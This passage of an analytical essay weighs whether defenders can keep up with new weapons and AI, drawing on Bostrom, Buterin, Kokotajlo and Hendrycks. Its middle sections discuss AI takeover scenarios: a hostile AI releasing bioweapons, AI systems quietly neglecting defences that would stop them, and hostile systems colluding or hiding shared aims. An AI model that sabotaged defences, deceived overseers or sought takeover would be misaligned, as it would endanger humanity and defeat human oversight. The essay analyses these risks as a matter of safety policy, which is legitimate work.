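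The worst wars also seem to be getting deadlier. By O'Keefe's reading of the chart, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several in each later century did. One reader suggested that the rate may have risen because later wars involved more of the world. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the global rate. The world wars involved much of the planet at once, so they could raise that rate without being deadlier for each country that fought. Either explanation is bad for an enclave. Hiroshima recovered with help from a country that was still largely intact, and such help is harder to find when many regions are at war together.

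O'Keefe's most important point is that an attacker needs only a temporary advantage. If a stronger state destroys a society, it makes no difference to the victims that defenders elsewhere catch up 50 years later. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. European inventions that let armies cross oceans were catastrophic for them, although world population kept growing.

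The historical record also leaves out any attack that nobody survived to record. Historians would find no examples whether the chance of such an attack was 1 percent or 50 percent per century, so they could not use the lack of examples to work out which was right. But an attack that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, and O'Keefe notes that past conflicts have killed barely more than 1 percent. If weapons become deadlier gradually, people should see some of these smaller catastrophes first. With a contagious pathogen there might be no such warning, because the same release could fail completely or infect billions.

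The record is also short for new technologies. Ten years without a catastrophic biological attack would rule out only an annual chance above about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Losses can also stay low while the price of defence rises. By Tabarrok's figures, American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold in total. He regards this as stability because the economy was growing and more of it was moving online. A town with a fixed income would have found the same protection harder to afford every year. Low losses may also partly reflect what people kept offline, since they move valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them.

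Tabarrok's argument depends on future attackers sharing their victims' weaknesses. O'Keefe doubts that an AI system would share them. He imagines an AI system making the atmosphere unbreathable, which would force people into sealed buildings but hardly affect the system if it no longer needed human workers. It could also keep its weapons secret, or design them so that people could not use them against it.

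The best test of stability would be to track the cost of protecting the same thing to the same standard. If the cost of keeping a hospital's network safe rose steadily for a decade relative to the cost of attacking it, Tabarrok's view would be in doubt, even if few hospitals were attacked.

### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Some optimists accept that new weapons will upset the balance but expect defenders to limit the damage by changing what they buy. They compare predictions of cheap, unstoppable attacks with old predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. If oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics factory that can replace each barrel with $150 worth of vegetable oil pays only $50 more. By the same reasoning, a new weapon should cost its target no more than the cheapest countermeasure.

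Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, and $200 million worth of guns and interceptor drones could protect it. The navy would buy them and lose $200 million instead of $10 billion. This would limit the navy's loss, but the defence would still be expensive compared with the attack, costing the navy $20,000 for each dollar the attacker spent.

The ceiling also disappears if the defender cannot pay for protection. The town of 2,000 in the earlier example had $25 million to spend and faced an expected loss of $150 million. If the cheapest protection against a new weapon cost $60 million, it would be worth buying, but the town could not afford it. A large country could, so adaptation protects rich defenders better than poor ones.

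Ukraine's defence against Shahed drones shows how well adaptation can work. Cheap interceptor drones made that defence affordable in less than two years, but Ukraine survived thousands of hits in the meantime. An enclave that one hit would destroy has to avoid being hit from the time a new weapon appears until its countermeasure is in place.

If destroying attacks happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the countermeasure takes T years, the chance of surviving the gap is:

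P = e^(−λT)

With one attack every five years on average and a two-year gap, the chance of surviving the gap is 67 percent. Shortening the gap to six months raises it to 90 percent. Each new weapon opens another gap. After ten weapons, the chance of having survived every gap is about 2 percent with two-year gaps and 37 percent with six-month gaps. In both cases the defender catches up every time, and a chart that recorded the balance once a decade might show no change.

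General-purpose protection, such as masks and thick roofs, can avoid the gap. An enclave should therefore spend first on barriers that work whether or not the weapon has been identified, and rely on adaptation for attacks it can survive several times.

The optimists' argument fails wherever no countermeasure is cheaper than the thing it protects. Missile defence already comes close to this. If interceptors in orbit were the only defence against a salvo of North Korean missiles, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the defender about $35 billion. Saving a major city may still be worth that much, but no small community could afford it.

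### Whether AI will strengthen both sides

Much of the recent argument concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a hostile AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including those in enclaves such as bunkers and submarines.

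In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the attacker gains extraordinary powers in this scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it by another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a further 1.5, which makes an 18-fold cut in total. He puts the overall range at 10 to 20 times and says this would stop even measles.

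The lower end of that range would not be enough to stop measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce this to between 0.7 and 1, which is just enough to stop the disease, but a tenfold cut would reduce it only to between 1.2 and 1.8. The disease would still spread much more slowly after a tenfold cut. If each person infects 15 others, one case leads to about 760,000 cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with about eight if each person infects 1.5. However, an engineered pathogen might spread more easily than measles, and people can isolate early only if a test can detect what they have.

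Buterin is also optimistic about software. He expects that attackers with better tools will find many flaws at first, but that developers will eventually use the same tools to find nearly all flaws before release. This is the saturation of the attack surface that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. His evidence is a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is a weak basis for a forecast. His better argument is that if vast numbers of superintelligent AI workers could not write secure code for the machines that keep people alive, they would probably be less dangerous than they are in the scenario.

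He sets three conditions for success. Consensus-1 must not control all the organisations responsible for physical security, and it must not be able to hack every defence at once or persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

He does not expect these measures to bring a complete victory. He thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Enclaves might add to this deterrent. If each of 50 enclaves independently had only a 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 92 percent. But survivors would deter an attacker only if they could later harm it, which 150 people living on stored rice probably could not do.

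In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario he helped to write, but he still expects the attacker to win. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make advanced AI loyal to anyone, so there are no trustworthy assistants to hand out. The leading company thinks it has solved this problem and lets its AI systems do most of the research. Those systems could fund impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them.

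Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for a friendly AI to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy system. But he expects that making a system trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d months on both sides and the defender is L months behind, the attacker's advantage is:

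2^(L/d)

| Time for capability to double | Advantage with a 3-month lead | Advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A fourfold advantage in speed could be very expensive to offset. In Lohn's model of layers that delay an intruder, if the attacker became four times as fast as the defender, the defender would need about 80 layers instead of 20.

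In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described when his argument would fail. If every AI system improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if the rate itself keeps rising, the leader's advantage grows. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first can use it to find the next improvement before anyone else.

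The British government's network test showed in 2026 that a small difference between models can already decide the result of an attack. But nobody was defending that network, so the test does not show what a defender with a slightly older model could have done.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems manageable because both a takeover and a wide programme of physical defence would require years of building. If the attacker needs three years to build robots and factories, a defender who starts six months later and needs two years will finish in time. The same defender will be 18 months late if the attacker needs only one year.

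Davidson's reply is stronger for some weapons than for others. An army of robots needs mines, factories and power stations, so construction delays affect the attacker at least as much as the defender. A pathogen might need only a laboratory, while the defender has to fit filters in millions of buildings. An enclave is in a better position than a country against a pathogen, because a town of 2,000 can buy masks for $100,000 and store them before any race begins, so it has much less to build afterwards.

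The two men also disagree about whether people would notice sabotage. Davidson suggests asking an AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and asking human experts for theirs. If the AI misses an excellent idea, that is some evidence it is hiding something. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compares the problem to one faced by outsiders who think an AI company should reform how it is run. They can list better policies than the company's but can't build a consensus that its failure to adopt them proves bad intent.

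Having several rival AI systems helps only if some of them side with people. Abram Demski, another participant, objected that all the best systems would belong to one coalition, which could withhold any defence that threatened its plans. Lukas Finnveden, also a participant, thinks several hostile systems might work together and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer a deal with humans and expose the others. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, and Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce a deal with a system much more intelligent than they are.

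These disagreements depend on whether the leading AI systems share hidden aims. If independent systems regularly exposed flaws in one another's defensive designs, including flaws their developers had planted as a test, Kokotajlo's case would be weaker. If they overlooked the same flaws, Buterin's second-strongest AI would offer little protection, because common-cause failure would affect the designers of the defence as well as its equipment.

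Surviving the first attack might also be insufficient. Kokotajlo points out that even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built with the combined industry of China and the United States. An enclave that survives a pandemic faces the same problem if its attacker remains in control outside.

Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky if it came in ten years than in three, and Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more time to build defences. *AI 2027* gives defenders very little time to do so, so its ending is weaker evidence of how they would fare after a decade of preparation.

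The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* responds to people who want to build superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from engineered plagues. A well-behaved superintelligence might develop excellent countermeasures, but AI could make dangerous biology easier before then. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability.

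Even simple defences can be slow to arrive. The programme to stockpile half-masks for American essential workers was still under way in 2026. Faster design with AI would not by itself let defence catch up with offence if people still took years to order, pay for and install the equipment.

### Whether prevention would be a better buy

Buterin wants most defensive technology to "armor the sheep" instead of trying to "hunt down all the wolves". He thinks a world without one dominant power could not run a universal surveillance system, and that a hostile AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

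Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical, but thinks it sometimes is not. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody could live in body armour all the time. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the safest course is to make sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

Bostrom gives the fullest argument for stopping attackers before they strike. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as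 the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false. Even if it were true, some enclaves might survive, since his definition allows for 85 percent of people to stay alive.

His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He suggests that more than one person in a million might want to use it and be impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but eight successes would be far too many if each released a pathogen that killed billions. For a 90 percent chance that nobody succeeded, the police could miss only about one attacker in 80,000.

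Bostrom shows that a modest improvement would achieve little. Nobody knows whether it would take one malicious user of a new weapon to devastate the world or many thousands. Halving the number of malicious users lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude across a range of three to six, this cuts the risk by 5 to 10 percent. Similarly, a barrier that halves each attacker's chance of success helps equally little, while one that cuts it a thousandfold is equivalent to reducing the number of attackers by three orders of magnitude. Measures that reduce either number by several orders of magnitude are therefore worth much more than small improvements to many things.

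Bostrom imagines extreme surveillance in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, computers would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check what the computers found. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total for eight billion people would be about $1.1 trillion a year. That is less than 1 percent of world output and close to the official cost estimate for 20 years of Golden Dome. Bostrom thinks the savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover it.

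False accusations and the risk of dictatorship may be greater difficulties than cost. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each of the 8,000 real attackers. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning about that many innocent people for each attacker. He also recognises that such a system could help a dictatorship stay in power permanently, and he doesn't reach a final judgement on whether the protection would be worth that danger.

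An enclave cannot buy this kind of prevention for itself. Watching its own 2,000 residents would cost $280,000 a year and would not stop an attacker on another continent. Prevention depends on nearly universal cooperation, because one state that refused to take part could leave everyone exposed. A town can buy masks and shelters without anyone else's agreement.

Bostrom also says that the danger from an easily made nuclear weapon would end once people could affordably prevent its explosions from doing unacceptable damage. He wants researchers to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. That would help only temporarily if destruction stays easier than protection however far technology advances, as he suspects may be true of nuclear weapons. Judging by the prices given earlier, he seems right about a city that an attacker targets directly,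 but not about fallout, because a new building can include fallout shelter for about $150 per person.

Some people who worry more about terrorists than about a hostile AI support prevention. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that AI often favours attack in biology and against critical infrastructure. They point out that pathogens multiply while scientists are still looking for a cure. Power and water systems can run for years with known software flaws because operators cannot shut the systems down, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced a shield against nuclear missiles. They conclude that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from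 terrorists and small hostile states, and spread technology widely only where it favours defence.

Their argument is strongest for defences that respond to a particular attack, such as cures and software updates. It is weaker for barriers that work without identifying the threat. A half-mask can protect its wearer before a cure exists, and a hand-operated water pump needs no software updates. An enclave can use both, although its power company may still be vulnerable. The best test of their view of biology would be a trial like the one Patel and colleagues propose on isolated military bases. If masks and cleaner air stopped ordinary infections there, the slow development of cures would matter less. If infections spread anyway, the case for restricting dangerous tools would be stronger.

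Restricting AI could let one actor get far ahead. Buterin thinks this is the main way defence becomes unrealistic, so he wants capable systems to spread widely enough to prevent it. But wider access would also help some of the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop. The right policy therefore depends on whether many weak attackers or one dominant attacker would be the greater danger.

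For most enclaves, prevention and protection work together. If the authorities stop 99 percent of attacks and the enclave would survive 99 percent of the rest, one attempt in 10,000 destroys it. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, which they would not if one hostile system controlled both the police and the enclave's filters. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured this kind of layering against AI-assisted biological attacks, including safeguards on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring, and preparations that reduce the harm when prevention fails.

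### Whether enclaves could encourage attacks

Protection can also make an attack more likely if the attacker has it. A sealed enclave could remove its owner's fear that a contagious weapon would spread back to them, as the neighbour's walls did in the earlier example of invented countries.

Suppose a government thinks that a biological attack would bring it a gain of 10 units, and that there is a 60 percent chance the disease will spread back and cause a loss of 50. The expected loss is 30, which exceeds the gain. If the government can protect 90 percent of what it values, the expected loss drops to 3 and the attack becomes worthwhile. Protecting more than two-thirds is enough to change the decision.

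If the intended victims are also protected well enough to cut the attacker's gain from 10 to 2, even the well-protected government again expects to lose by attacking. The danger is greatest while only the attacker has protection, which is a reason to sell masks and shelters to everyone at about the same time and to share their designs openly.

Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. Bostrom argues that the Cold War would have been much less stable if either side could have struck first and survived relatively unharmed. Submarines helped because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all, so retaliation remained likely. A village shelter would not weaken that deterrent, but shelters for a nuclear-armed country's whole population could if they worked well enough.

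Ordinary enclaves probably add little to this danger, because a reckless government can build its own shelters whether or not the public has any. At about $7,700 per person for materials, bubbles for 1,000 leaders and their families would cost $7.7 million, a trivial sum for a state that can make biological weapons. But such a government may also want to keep its cities, farms and army, in which case it would still have reason to fear disease even with its leaders sheltered.

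The long record of shelters in Switzerland and Finland is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor test because neither country has a catastrophic weapon to use. It would be more worrying if a state with a biological weapons programme secretly vaccinated its soldiers, or built sealed shelters for its officials, against a disease that had not appeared anywhere.

A hostile AI would not need a shelter from disease, because it cannot fall ill. But until robots could run power stations and repair computers, it would depend on people to do that work, and a plague that killed them would threaten the AI too. The spread of capable robots would therefore remove one of the few reasons for such an attacker to hold back.
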